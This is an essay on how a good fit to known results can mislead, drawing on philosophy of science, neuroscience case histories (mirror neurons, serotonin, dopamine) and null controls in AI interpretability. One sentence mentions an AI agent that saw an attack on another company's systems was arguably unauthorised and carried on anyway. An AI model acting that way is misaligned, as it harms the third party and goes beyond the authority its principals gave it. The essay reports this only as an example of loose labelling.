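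A deference direction works in much the same way. If a team computes it from prompts on which the chatbot agrees with the user's opinions, those prompts determine the direction, assuming there is one. The other five findings could then be real tests, even if they were published years ago. The team in the example can't use them this way, because it looked at all six findings when choosing its direction from 200 candidates.

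Alan Musgrave objected that if it matters how a theory was built, two scientists who reach the same theory by different routes would have different amounts of evidence for it. Worrall answers by asking whether anyone needed the result to arrive at the theory, not whether a particular person used it, which makes support a matter of logic again. Schindler raises the more practical objection that outsiders usually can't tell what a scientist had in mind while building a theory, though they can be sure it wasn't built around a result that didn't exist yet. This matters a lot in interpretability, where people have usually read the behavioural findings before they look inside the model.

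### When the history of a theory is informative

Roger White argued in 2003 that a successful prediction is valuable for what it reveals about the theorist. He compared the theorist to an archer, whose hits are evidence of how well they aim. If a theorist designed a theory to match a result, the match has an obvious explanation and is no evidence of how well the theorist aims at the truth. White thinks this holds even for well-informed judges, because nobody can fully see how reliable their own methods are.

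Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation is a defect only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the random errors in the data along with the real pattern. They use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

$$\text{score}=\log P(\text{data}\mid\text{best-fitting version})-k,$$

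where $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. Say that a straight line with two of them reaches a log probability of −20, and a wiggly curve with nine reaches −15. The curve fits better, but the line scores −22 against −24, so it should do better on new data.

In Hitchcock and Sober's story, Penny builds a theory from the first part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. If readers can score both theories on fit and number of adjustable parameters, it makes no difference who predicted what. If they can't, Penny's success is a reason to think that she didn't overfit. Readers can't compute such scores for most claims about a mechanism in a language model, because papers rarely count everything the team could have adjusted. By Hitchcock and Sober's argument, new predictions should therefore count for more here, but only as evidence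 against overfitting.

Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* argues that scientists are less likely to have manipulated data that a hypothesis accommodates than data it predicts. Researchers who have announced a prediction may be tempted to manipulate the results that test it, but nobody could have faked older results to suit an explanation that didn't yet exist. If the six deference findings came from teams with no stake in the deference direction, that is a reason to trust the findings themselves.

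### How a good fit comes about

Researchers commonly look at their results, form a hypothesis that matches them, and then present it as the one they started with. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, compares it to a Texan who shoots at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes, and shows them to his friends as proof that he is a good shot.

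Rubin nevertheless thinks it is premature to blame HARKing when published results fail to replicate. He argues, among other things, that critics overlook how peer review and public data protect against it. That argument is reasonable when readers can redo the whole analysis. To do so for the deference direction, they would need the 199 rejected candidates as well as the chosen one.

This can happen without dishonesty. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, show that the problem can arise even when researchers stated their hypothesis in advance and ran only one analysis. A general hypothesis leaves many details open, and the data can influence how researchers fill them in. In one study discussed in Gelman (2014), *Questions about too good to be true*, the open details include which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to look at. This is why Gelman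 (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, says that readers need to know both how many analyses the researchers ran and what the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently. An interpretability team has similar choices about which layer to read, which words to average over and how active a direction must be to count as active.

Known results are even easier to fit when a label is loose enough to cover opposite behaviours. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* discusses an AI agent that noted in its written reasoning that an attack on another company's systems was arguably unauthorised, then carried on. We could say that finishing the task mattered more to the agent than staying within its authority, but if it had stopped, we could just as easily have said that it understood the limit and chose to respect it. Similarly, "deference" can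 describe both a chatbot's praise for a weak essay, as deference to the writer, and its harsh criticism of the same essay, as deference to a request for honesty.

A team can also choose which findings to explain. There is no official list of deferential behaviours, so the team can treat a finding that doesn't fit as a separate topic and leave it out without saying so.

### Two hundred candidates and six findings

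Some arithmetic shows how much difference all this makes. Suppose that none of the 200 candidate directions has anything to do with deference. The team counts a candidate as fitting a finding if it is more active than usual in that situation, and by luck this happens half the time. The chance that a given candidate fits all six findings is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^6=\tfrac1{64}.$$

Among 200 candidates, about three will therefore fit everything. The chance that at least one will is

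$$1-\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{200}\approx 0.96.$$

So this procedure would produce a "deference direction" 96% of the time even if the model didn't have one. By Mayo's standard, the six findings are barely a test of the claim that it does.

The team then writes down four new predictions and tests every surviving candidate on them. At the same odds, a candidate that survived by luck has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four, so the expected number of lucky candidates falls from 3.1 to about 0.2. If many teams did this, and half of them had one genuine deference direction among their 200 candidates that passed every test, the share of surviving candidates that are genuine would rise from about one in seven after the six known findings to about seven in ten after the four predictions.

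The arithmetic-transformer project ran a similar test on a small scale. It trained a tiny model to add three-digit numbers and looked for the components that did the addition. It then froze the list of candidate mechanisms and tested them on data it had not yet used. Some passed, but others that had fit the original examples very well failed.

New predictions aren't the only way to get rid of lucky candidates. The team could also use a stricter criterion of fit.

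| Chance of fitting one finding by luck | Expected lucky candidates after six known findings | After four new predictions as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0002 | 0.00000002 |

With a 1-in-4 criterion, fewer candidates would match all six old findings by luck than would pass all ten tests under the loose criterion. So old results can be strong evidence, as Mayo and Worrall both say. But the team must settle the criterion before seeing how candidates score, for instance in a published protocol. If it tries several cut-offs and keeps the one that its favourite candidate passes, the chance of passing by luck is higher than the team reports.

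Choosing which findings to count makes a chance fit even more likely. If the literature contained ten findings about deference, and the team could drop up to four that didn't fit, 386 of the 1,024 possible patterns of hits and misses would qualify. With the 1-in-2 criterion, about 75 of the 200 meaningless candidates would qualify.

All these figures assume that fitting one finding by luck doesn't make a candidate more likely to fit another. That is doubtful for the two findings about insistent users, because a candidate that only responds to insistence would fit both. If the six findings came in three such pairs, and any candidate that fitted one finding in a pair also fitted the other, the chance of fitting all six by luck would be 1 in 8, and about 25 candidates would do so. New predictions can have the same problem. A direction that fits the praise of weak essays by accident may well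 fit the praise of weak poems for the same reason, so a good prediction should be about a different kind of situation.

The 96% figure also assumes that the candidates are independent. If the 200 were really 20 groups of ten near-copies, the expected number of lucky candidates would still be about three, but the chance of getting any would drop to 27%. If any did pass, at least ten would pass together, and the team might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

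### The argument over "Bayesian just-so stories"

Psychologists and neuroscientists have had this dispute about Bayesian theories of the mind, which hold that people perceive, read and reason in ways close to the best possible, given uncertain information. These models need priors (what a person believes beforehand), likelihoods (how probable the evidence is under each possibility) and a utility function (how good or bad each outcome would be). In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argued that modellers could alter all three to suit the data, so the models could "explain almost any behavior as optimal" and were unfalsifiable. They added that the theories rarely predicted data better than non-Bayesian ones.

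For example, a modeller can explain people's beliefs about sharks as rational whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger. If they overestimate it, the modeller can say that news reports gave them a high prior, or that missing a real shark is worse than a needless scare. If they underestimate it, the modeller can point to the rarity of attacks or to what people would lose by giving up swimming.

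Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had misdescribed why researchers build these models and how they use them. They also objected that Bowers and Davis hadn't compared the Bayesian framework with specific alternatives. Griffiths and his co-authors argued that if a solution is optimal, researchers can explain a behaviour by the purpose it serves. Bowers and Davis answered that, in practice, people treat a model's success as evidence that the mind is close to optimal.

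*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* used a series of case studies to make a related criticism, that modellers' choice of tasks, and of a model for each task, undermined the general conclusion. This is the shark problem combined with the freedom to leave out awkward findings.

Both sides have a good point. If the Bayesian framework is a language for writing down models, its flexibility is no more a fault than algebra's is. But then a good fit can't show that minds are near-optimal. To show that, a modeller would have to fix the priors and costs from other evidence, as the physicist fixed the wavelength, and then predict judgements not used to fix them. The demand for specific alternatives is also fair, and it applies to the deference team. The alternative explanation "the user sounds annoyed" might fit the same six findings just as well, and the team should report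 how well it fits.

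## The record of mirror neurons and other brain explanations

The argument about Bayesian models was largely about whether any evidence could count against them. Neuroscientists have also proposed single mechanisms to explain many findings, and some of those proposals are old enough to have a track record. The record is fullest for mirror neurons, because researchers used them to explain at least half a dozen human abilities and then tested many of those explanations.

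### Cells that fire when a monkey acts and when it watches

In the summer of 1991 Vittorio Gallese, a neuroscientist at the University of Parma, was recording from single neurons in macaque monkeys to study how the brain represents movement. According to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), he picked up some objects to show them to a monkey before the experiment began, and neurons that had fired when the monkey grasped the objects now fired as it watched him pick them up. Gallese and his adviser, Giacomo Rizzolatti, described the cells in 1992 and named them mirror neurons in 1996.

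The recordings came from F5, an area that helps plan movements. Dinstein, Thomas and colleagues (2008) report in *A mirror up to nature* that about 17% of the neurons there responded both when the monkey made a movement and when it saw someone else make it. Only a third of those, or about 6% of all the neurons, responded to just one movement. Later studies found similar cells in a parietal area, further back in the brain. A few of them responded differently to grasping something to eat it and grasping it to put it somewhere, whether the monkey was acting or watching.

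These cells offered a possible explanation of how people understand one another. If seeing a hand grasp a cup activates the neurons you would use to grasp it yourself, you could simulate the movement and notice what you would be trying to do. Theorists soon used this idea to explain how people read intentions, imitate, feel empathy and work out what others believe. Some also proposed that listeners understand speech by matching words to the movements for saying them, and some thought language had evolved this way. Autistic people often find several of these things difficult, so a fault in the mirror system seemed a possible cause of autism. Some scholars claimed that mirror neurons "will do for psychology what DNA did for biology".

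Dinstein and his co-authors point out that the monkey experiments hadn't measured imitation, empathy or language, or even whether the monkeys understood what they saw. They suggested switching off the mirror areas with a drug to see whether a monkey could still understand other animals' movements. Most research, though, was not done on animals. In *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues examined 1,678 articles that cite the most influential papers on mirror neurons in monkeys. Only 8% reported experiments on animals, while 60% reported experiments on people and 32% were theoretical or review articles.

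### Looking for mirror neurons in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a human brain, so many human studies used functional MRI, which tracks activity in cubes of tissue. Each cube is usually about 3 millimetres across and contains a huge number of neurons. Even in the monkey brain areas that have mirror neurons, most cells are of other kinds, so activity in a cube could easily come from those other cells. Watching a movement also activates many other parts of the brain, including the primary visual cortex, where nobody expects to find mirror neurons.

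Dinstein and colleagues write that most studies ignored activity outside two areas that seemed to match the monkey mirror neuron areas, and credited mirror neurons with the activity inside them. Some researchers did so even when people were only watching moving shapes. This reasoning was circular because the researchers assumed the presence of the cells they were looking for. The areas were also poorly defined, and reported locations for one of them differed by up to 3 centimetres. An interpretability team would make the same mistake if it named a direction "deference" and then counted any activity along it as deference.

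Later studies recorded directly from human brains. Marco Iacoboni and others found mirror neurons in several brain areas of 21 people having surgery for epilepsy, according to Hughes (2010), *Imaging study refutes mirror neuron theory of autism*. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, recorded from two paralysed people as they intended or watched hand actions. In the motor cortex, 45% of the recorded units (single neurons or small clusters) responded to intended actions and 11% to watched ones. In a parietal area, the figures were 46% and 26%. When the two people had to intend one action while watching another, the parietal area encoded the watched action only if it mattered for the task. These studies suggest that people do have cells with mirror properties, but in the two areas Bougou, Gamez and colleagues recorded, fewer units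 responded to watching than to intending.

### Recognising actions and reading intentions

Heyes and Catmur (2021), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed a decade of research on the main claims about what mirror neurons do, and reached a different conclusion for each ability. They concluded that mirror areas contribute to understanding actions by helping with basic processing, such as telling one type of grip from another, but don't help with inferring what somebody intends.

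The word "understanding" had covered both recognising a movement, such as a hand twisting, and working out its purpose, such as opening a jar. *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* (Thompson, Bird and Catmur, 2022) used a task designed to separate the two. Participants saw a picture of a mimed hand action and judged whether a short phrase matched it. The phrase described either the movement ("to turn") or the purpose ("to open"). The pictures were the same in both conditions, and the phrases were similar in length, familiarity and abstractness. For comparison, participants also answered questions about household appliances.

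In the first experiment, 36 people did this while the researchers applied magnetic pulses either to a mirror area in the left frontal lobe or to a control site at the top of the head. Pulses to the mirror area slowed people down on the hand task. They took 885 milliseconds to answer, compared with 788 when the pulses went to the control site. For appliances, the times were 759 and 720, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

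The slowing was about the same for movements as for purposes. A team that had tested only purposes could have concluded that the area reads intentions. But people may have to recognise a movement before they can work out its purpose, in which case disrupting the first step would delay both answers. The results fit this explanation, since people who slowed down more on movements also slowed down more on purposes, and after the researchers allowed for the slowing on movements, they found no sign of a separate effect on purposes. We would also expect equal slowing if the area both recognised movements and worked out their purposes, so this experiment alone couldn't settle the question.

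In the second experiment, the researchers scanned 37 people doing the same task. They identified 21 mirror regions, which were active both when people performed actions and when they watched them. Nine of these regions responded more to recognising hand movements than to the appliance task. None of the 21 responded more to purposes than to movements, but four regions outside the mirror system did, and separate tasks had already linked those four to thinking about other people's reasons or beliefs.

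This is good evidence that mirror areas do not identify intentions by themselves. The deference team would need a similar check, because its direction might only represent that the user has a view, and all six behaviours might need that information.

The experiment was limited, however, by its use of still pictures, because defenders of the intention claim think that intentions show in how people move. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critics object that one movement can serve many purposes, so simulating it wouldn't reveal which purpose somebody has. Defenders answer that people move slightly differently depending on what they plan to do next. They can also cite a 2020 study by Patri and others in which disrupting a parietal mirror area made people worse at attributing intentions to actions.

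Mirror neurons seem to carry the kind of information that understanding others' actions would require. *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons* (Dolan, 2026) describes recordings from 433 neurons in two macaques. The monkeys reached for four objects that called for different grips, and watched a person do the same. The researchers analysed 240 mirror neurons and found that their combined firing patterns tracked details such as hand speed and finger position in both cases, although individual cells rarely fired the same way for doing and watching. One of the researchers, Vassilis Raos, said that the study did not establish what mirror neurons contribute to understanding others. Testing that would require disrupting the cells and seeing whether the monkey misjudges what will happen next.

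### Imitation and speech

Imitation is the best-supported extension of the original claim about mirror neurons. Heyes and Catmur found strong evidence from brain-damaged patients, brain stimulation and brain imaging that mirror areas help people copy how others move their bodies. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* describes stimulation experiments in which inhibiting a frontal mirror area made people worse at imitating, while exciting it made them better at imitating sounds. These results would be hard to explain if the neurons were active during imitation but didn't contribute to it.

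The evidence from speech was worse for the theory, because the strong version made a clear prediction. The cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok argued in 2009 that if people use one mechanism both to produce and to understand speech, damage to it should destroy both abilities. He collected studies of people with damage to the brain areas used to produce speech and found that they could still understand it, so the strong version was wrong. A weaker version has survived, because Heyes and Catmur found compelling evidence that the motor system helps people tell speech sounds apart when there is background noise. They thought it was still unclear whether mirror neurons in particular were responsible.

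### The broken mirror account of autism

The most ambitious extension, the broken mirror theory, was that a faulty mirror system causes the social difficulties of autism. Evidence for it came from a study in which Iacoboni and others scanned ten autistic children and ten other children as they looked at and copied emotional faces. Both groups copied the faces equally well, but the autistic children had less activity in a frontal mirror area.

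Other support came from mu waves, a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity that weakens when people move or watch someone else move. In a 2005 study by Oberman and others, autistic people's mu waves weakened when they moved their own hands but showed no clear change when they watched a hand move. In *Reflecting on the mirror neuron system in autism*, Hamilton (2013) notes that the researchers didn't test whether this pattern differed between the autistic and comparison groups. An effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another without the groups clearly differing. By 2012 researchers had published six such studies, with a total of 92 autistic participants. Hamilton rated one as evidence of an abnormal mirror system, two as evidence of a normal one, and three as mixed.

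Ilan Dinstein and others published a more direct test in 2010, which Hughes describes. They scanned ten autistic men and ten men without autism. In one part, the men watched the same hand gesture six times or six different gestures. In another, they made the gestures themselves. Neurons that respond to a particular gesture usually become less active when it is repeated, so a drop in activity suggests that an area can tell gestures apart. Mirror areas showed this drop in both groups, both when the men watched gestures and when they made them, and the two groups had similar average activity.

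The autistic men's responses did vary more. Dinstein and colleagues had raised this possibility two years earlier, warning that a noisier response of normal strength could look weak in a standard analysis. That would explain some of the earlier findings without any damage to mirror neurons.

The 2010 study wasn't conclusive. With ten people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Iacoboni also rejected the study's logic, because most mirror neurons respond to several actions that share a goal rather than to one exact movement. In 2013 Caggiano and others reported that mirror neurons in area F5 of the monkey brain don't respond less when the monkey sees an action repeated. If human mirror neurons are similar, other cells may have caused the drop that Dinstein's group measured.

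The case against the broken mirror theory is convincing because several other kinds of test agree. Hamilton, Brindley and Frith (2007) asked 25 autistic children and 31 others to copy an adult who touched dots on a table. Children without autism tend to touch the right dot with the wrong hand because they copy the goal rather than the movement. The autistic children made the same mistake, although they did worse on tests of working out what other people think. Sowden, Koehne and colleagues had 60 autistic adults lift a finger while watching a hand lift either the same finger or a different one. Like the comparison group, they were faster when the fingers matched. Enticott, Kennedy and colleagues (*Interpersonal motor resonance in autism spectrum disorder*, 2013) measured how the motor cortex responds to watched actions in 32 autistic people and 32 others, and found evidence against a general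 mirror deficit.

The theory also did badly on a test based on Reichenbach's principle. If one fault causes autistic people's difficulties, the severity of those difficulties should be correlated. Dinstein and his co-authors noted in 2008 that autistic people's ability to imitate varies a great deal but isn't correlated with their language development or everyday skills. A fault in mirror neurons also wouldn't obviously explain why many autistic people are unusually sensitive to sounds or unusually good at noticing visual detail.

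Scientists still report differences in these brain areas. *Execution, imitation and observation of naturalistic actions in autistic children and adolescents* cites several studies in which autistic adults had atypical activity in the frontal mirror area, both when they made movements and when they watched them. But "atypical" can mean more activity than usual or less. *Differential mirror neuron system (MNS) activation during action observation* (Chan and Han, 2020) combined earlier scanning studies and found extra activity in a right frontal mirror area, the opposite of what Iacoboni's group had found in children. If either result can count as a broken mirror, the theory has the same problem as the explanation of people's beliefs about sharks.

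Supporters changed the theory in two ways. Vilayanur Ramachandran, one of its best-known advocates, replied to the new evidence by saying that the mirror system itself might be normal in autism while its connections, or the areas it connects to, were not, as quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Broken mirror’ concept of autism challenged*. His suggestion could be true, but it is an ad hoc repair unless someone says which connections fail and what their failure would do.

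Rizzolatti and Fabbri-Destro made a better revision in 2010 that was specific enough to check. They limited the proposed fault to neurons that represent sequences of actions, such as reaching for food and then eating it, and dropped any direct claim about language or emotion. They also had experimental support. Cattaneo and others had reported in 2007 that children without autism start to use their mouth muscles while they are still reaching for food, but autistic children do so late. When Pascolo and Cattarinussi repeated the experiment, however, neither group used those muscles early. Both studies were small, with eight and seven autistic children respectively.

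Hamilton found 25 studies comparing mirror responses in people with and without autism, and 36 review articles on the subject. That imbalance had practical effects. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* describes programmes, supported by little evidence, that tried to improve autistic children's ability to imitate, partly in the hope of activating their mirror neurons.

### What defenders say now, and the rival account

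The Parma researchers Bonini and Gallese, with colleagues, argue that the idea of mirror neurons has evolved rather than failed. They accept that there is now basic agreement on the role of mirror areas in perceiving actions, distinguishing speech sounds and imitating. They also describe cells with similar properties in other parts of the brain and other species, including birds, bats and rodents.

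Some of this newer work includes the causal tests that the early work lacked. In rats, for example, neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex respond when another rat is in pain. After researchers silenced that area with a drug, rats froze less than usual when they saw another rat receive a shock. This suggests that the area helps rats react to each other's distress, which is a modest form of the empathy claim.

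But these aren't the cells that Gallese found in 1991. The original definition required a neuron to respond to other animals' actions, but not to objects or to actions with tools. Researchers have since relaxed those conditions, and Bonini and his co-authors say that recent large recordings would have yielded far fewer mirror neurons under the old definition. Hickok thinks the concept broadened into an "untestable theory". His complaint seems fair when people use the rat experiments to support claims about how humans understand actions, because nobody has shown that the two cases share a mechanism as well as a name and a general principle.

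Cecilia Heyes instead argues that a neuron acquires mirror properties when an animal repeatedly does something and sees it done at the same time, as when a parent imitates a baby or two people dance in step. This is the same general-purpose learning that lets a dog connect a bell with food. Heyes told BrainFacts, for its article *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, that "it's very easy to make mirror neurons" and just as easy to stop them from working that way.

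Experiments support Heyes's view that mirror neurons acquire their matching properties through learning. The human mirror system usually responds more to the sight of hand movements than foot movements, but this can reverse after people practise moving their hands while watching feet and moving their feet while watching hands. Monkeys' mirror neurons can also start responding to tool use after long training with tools. If Heyes is right, the fact that these neurons match seeing with doing doesn't show that they evolved for understanding others, because the matching could be a by-product of associative learning.

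Mirror neurons could be useful however they arise. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that neurons might acquire their mirror properties through association and then contribute to understanding actions. The Parma group thinks an inherited plan also guides this process, but doubts that any experiment will settle whether it does, because animals start to gain relevant experience so early in life. Explaining how the cells arise therefore doesn't establish what they do, which has to be tested by experiments on each ability attributed to them.

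### Serotonin and depression

In 1967 the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen suggested that a shortage of serotonin, a chemical that neurons use to send signals, might cause depression. The idea connected the effects of antidepressant drugs, measurements of serotonin in patients, and experiments that lowered people's tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. Coppen was fairly cautious. *Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023) points out that he also discussed other possible causes, including noradrenaline and the stress hormone cortisol.

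*The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) is an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews. It covers research on serotonin and its breakdown product in body fluids, serotonin receptors, the protein that carries serotonin back into neurons, the gene for that protein, how that gene interacts with stress, and tryptophan experiments. The review found no convincing evidence that depression is associated with, or caused by, lower serotonin levels or activity.

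Critics thought this was too strong. *A leaky umbrella has little value* accuses the review of reporting data selectively and misinterpreting some of the drug and imaging research. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* objects that the review mixed existing reviews with individual studies and didn't explain how it chose those studies. For example, the review included ten recent tryptophan studies of healthy volunteers but left out an imaging study that had found an effect in people with major depression.

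The two sides are partly defending different claims. The first set of critics says the serotonin system is "implicated" in depression, which could be true even if most depressed people have normal serotonin levels. Their objections weaken the review as a survey of the evidence, but they don't show that a serotonin shortage is the general cause of depression. The simple shortage theory therefore still lacks good support, though serotonin may play a smaller role.

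Evidence that antidepressants work doesn't settle the question either. Paracetamol relieves headaches, but nobody thinks a lack of paracetamol causes them. Similarly, a steering experiment can change a language model's behavior without showing what normally causes that behavior.

### Dopamine and surprise

A third account made much more exact claims. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that brief changes in the activity of dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. At each moment, the error is

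$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}},$$

where $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $V_{\text{now}}$ and $V_{\text{next}}$ are the rewards the animal expects before and after that moment, and $\gamma$ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and ignore $\gamma$. At first the monkey doesn't know what the light means, so the juice is a surprise. Once it has learned, the surprise comes at the light instead.

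| Event | Error before learning | Error after learning |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | +1 |
| The juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. They fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly, and after training they fire at the light instead. If the juice doesn't come, their firing dips around the time it was due. The theory therefore predicts when firing should rise, fall or stay the same. Some of the recordings were older than the theory, so the agreement was partly post hoc. But the formula came from computer scientists' work on learning by trial and error, and nobody had designed it to fit those neurons.

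Researchers have also tested the causal part of the claim. An animal that already knows that a sound means sugar usually learns little about a light that comes on with the sound, because the sugar is no surprise. In 2013 Steinberg and others activated rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived. The rats then learned about the light, as they should if a burst of dopamine acts as a surprise signal.

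Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, extend the original claim, arguing that these signals contribute to kinds of learning well beyond attaching a value to a cue. Newer work challenges the claim's foundations. In the standard model, each pairing of a cue and a reward closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the animal's expectation and the reward. If the fraction is one-tenth, the animal has learned 41% of the reward's value after five pairings and over 99% after fifty. More pairings in an hour should therefore mean more learning.

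*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published in 2026, reports that this isn't so in mice. Across many conditions, the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, mice learn ten times as much from each one, so five pairings in an hour teach them about as much as fifty. A supporter of the old model could let the fraction grow with the time between rewards, but would then need to explain why the two grow in proportion.

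In the rival theory, ANCCR, animals look back from a reward to see what came before it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that dopamine, in this theory, signals that two events are causally connected, not that a prediction was wrong.

Qian and others tried to choose between the theories by giving animals extra rewards that weakened the link between a cue and its reward. The animals' response to the cue weakened less when a second cue signaled the extra rewards, which Qian's group took as evidence for prediction error. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* counters that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, which would protect the original association. This adds an assumption, but researchers could test it by using cues that animals are unlikely to confuse. It's still unclear which theory will prove correct, or whether the correct one will combine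 parts of both.

### Why some of these claims lasted better than others

The claims that did well made fairly exact predictions. The dopamine formula gives the direction and timing of a change in firing, and the imitation claim implies that disrupting the mirror areas will make people worse at copying movements. The claim that "mirror neurons support understanding" was too vague to test until researchers including Thompson and colleagues split understanding into two processes. A precise claim can still be wrong, as Hickok showed for speech. The current challenge to the dopamine formula is possible because the formula is precise enough for researchers to identify which assumption conflicts with the mice's behaviour.

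Causal tests mattered as much. The evidence for imitation and for dopamine includes experiments that changed the brain and then measured behaviour, but most of the evidence for the broken mirror theory came from comparing autistic and non-autistic people. Even a reliable difference in their mirror systems wouldn't have shown that the difference caused autistic people's social difficulties, since years of different social experience could also change how the mirror system responds. Each claim about mirror neurons needed its own causal test, so evidence that they contribute to imitation gave little support to the claims that they explain autism or how people understand intentions.

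Researchers also differed in how they responded when claims failed. Heyes and Catmur kept the claims about imitation and simple action recognition and dropped those about intentions and autism, leaving a smaller theory that is much easier to trust. Ramachandran kept the autism claim by moving the fault somewhere else. If the deference direction turned out to affect only two of the six behaviours, its team would face the same choice, and reporting that it explains those two would be a respectable result.

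This comparison needs caution because the dopamine account was about one signal and one kind of learning, and scientists could record from the relevant neurons and switch them on in animals. Empathy and autism are far harder to study. The dopamine account's supporters may have been precise because their subject was easier, not because they were better scientists. I also knew how all three cases turned out when I compared them, so the differences I found are themselves a post hoc fit to only three cases.

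These cases also don't show how often unifying claims fail. I chose mirror neurons and serotonin because their problems are famous, and dopamine as a contrast. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to list all the unifying claims neuroscientists made in some period, without knowing the outcomes, and then check how each turned out. Many would probably be obscure, and some would still be in dispute, like global workspace theory, the account of consciousness behind a recent claim about language models. Until someone does that, the failure of mirror neurons is a poor argument against a new mechanism.

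## Control experiments on how easily a convincing explanation arises

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They analysed the scans with methods that were common at the time. Sixteen of the 8,064 small cubes of tissue seemed to become more active when a photograph was on the screen.

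At the threshold Bennett's group used, about one cube in 1,000 passes by chance, so roughly eight should pass even if nothing is happening. When they corrected for the number of cubes, the activity disappeared. Searching 200 candidate directions for one that fits has the same problem, but everybody knew beforehand that a dead salmon does no social reasoning. Since the uncorrected method found signs of it anyway, the same finding in a living person would be weak evidence.

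The salmon scan is a null control, a run of the same analysis on a case where the claimed mechanism cannot exist. AI researchers can easily create such a case by replacing a network's learned numbers with random ones. The resulting network produces gibberish and has never learned to flatter, so if a method finds a flattery mechanism in it, the finding is false.

### What a null control can show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment on BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some patterns passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A probe trained on the same activations also did better than guessing.

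A correction for the number of patterns tested would remove the weak correlations, as it did for the salmon. It wouldn't remove results that are much better than chance but no better than those from a random network. A random network can produce such results because its weights scramble the text in a consistent way. The word "wonderful" produces one pattern of numbers and "awful" produces another, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe then picks up real information about the reviews that the network itself didn't learn.

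How much a good result supports a mechanism depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{good result}\mid\text{mechanism present})}{P(\text{good result}\mid\text{mechanism absent})}.$$

If a method gives an equally good result on nine out of ten random networks, the likelihood ratio for the claim is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which would raise the claim's probability from 20% to at most 22%. If the method does so on one in 20, the ratio could be as high as 20, and the probability could rise from 20% to 83%.

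*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the trained network's result with results from several randomised copies of that network. With $B$ copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

The deference team could run its whole search on randomised copies of its chatbot. If the prompts for all six situations often contain phrases like "I think" or "are you sure", some direction in a randomised copy would probably respond to those phrases. The team would then find a "deference direction" in a network that can't hold a conversation.

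If the direction appeared only in the trained chatbot, the team would know that training had produced it, but not that it represents deference. The team could also shuffle the labels on its prompts, to see whether its method finds a direction even when the labels are meaningless, or test a copy of the model from partway through training. If that copy rarely defers but the direction already separates the prompts just as well, the direction is probably tracking some other difference between the prompts.

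### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

The best-known control of this kind in AI, from 2018, tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the label an image classifier gave it. Julius Adebayo and others randomised a classifier's weights and found that some popular methods for making these maps still produced much the same results. Those methods were behaving like edge detectors, and the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird" whether or not the classifier used it. Other methods produced different maps after the randomisation, as they should, so the control separated better methods from worse ones.

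Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and on three kinds of untrained or randomised copies of those models. As a further control, they gave each word fragment in the trained models new random numbers every time it occurred, so the autoencoder had nothing consistent to find.

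They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a separate language model read the passages that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. It then used that description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model they tested, scores for features from the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the further control were close to chance.

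One feature from a random, untrained network responded to the letters "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model gave a plausible but unfounded explanation, that the feature responded to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

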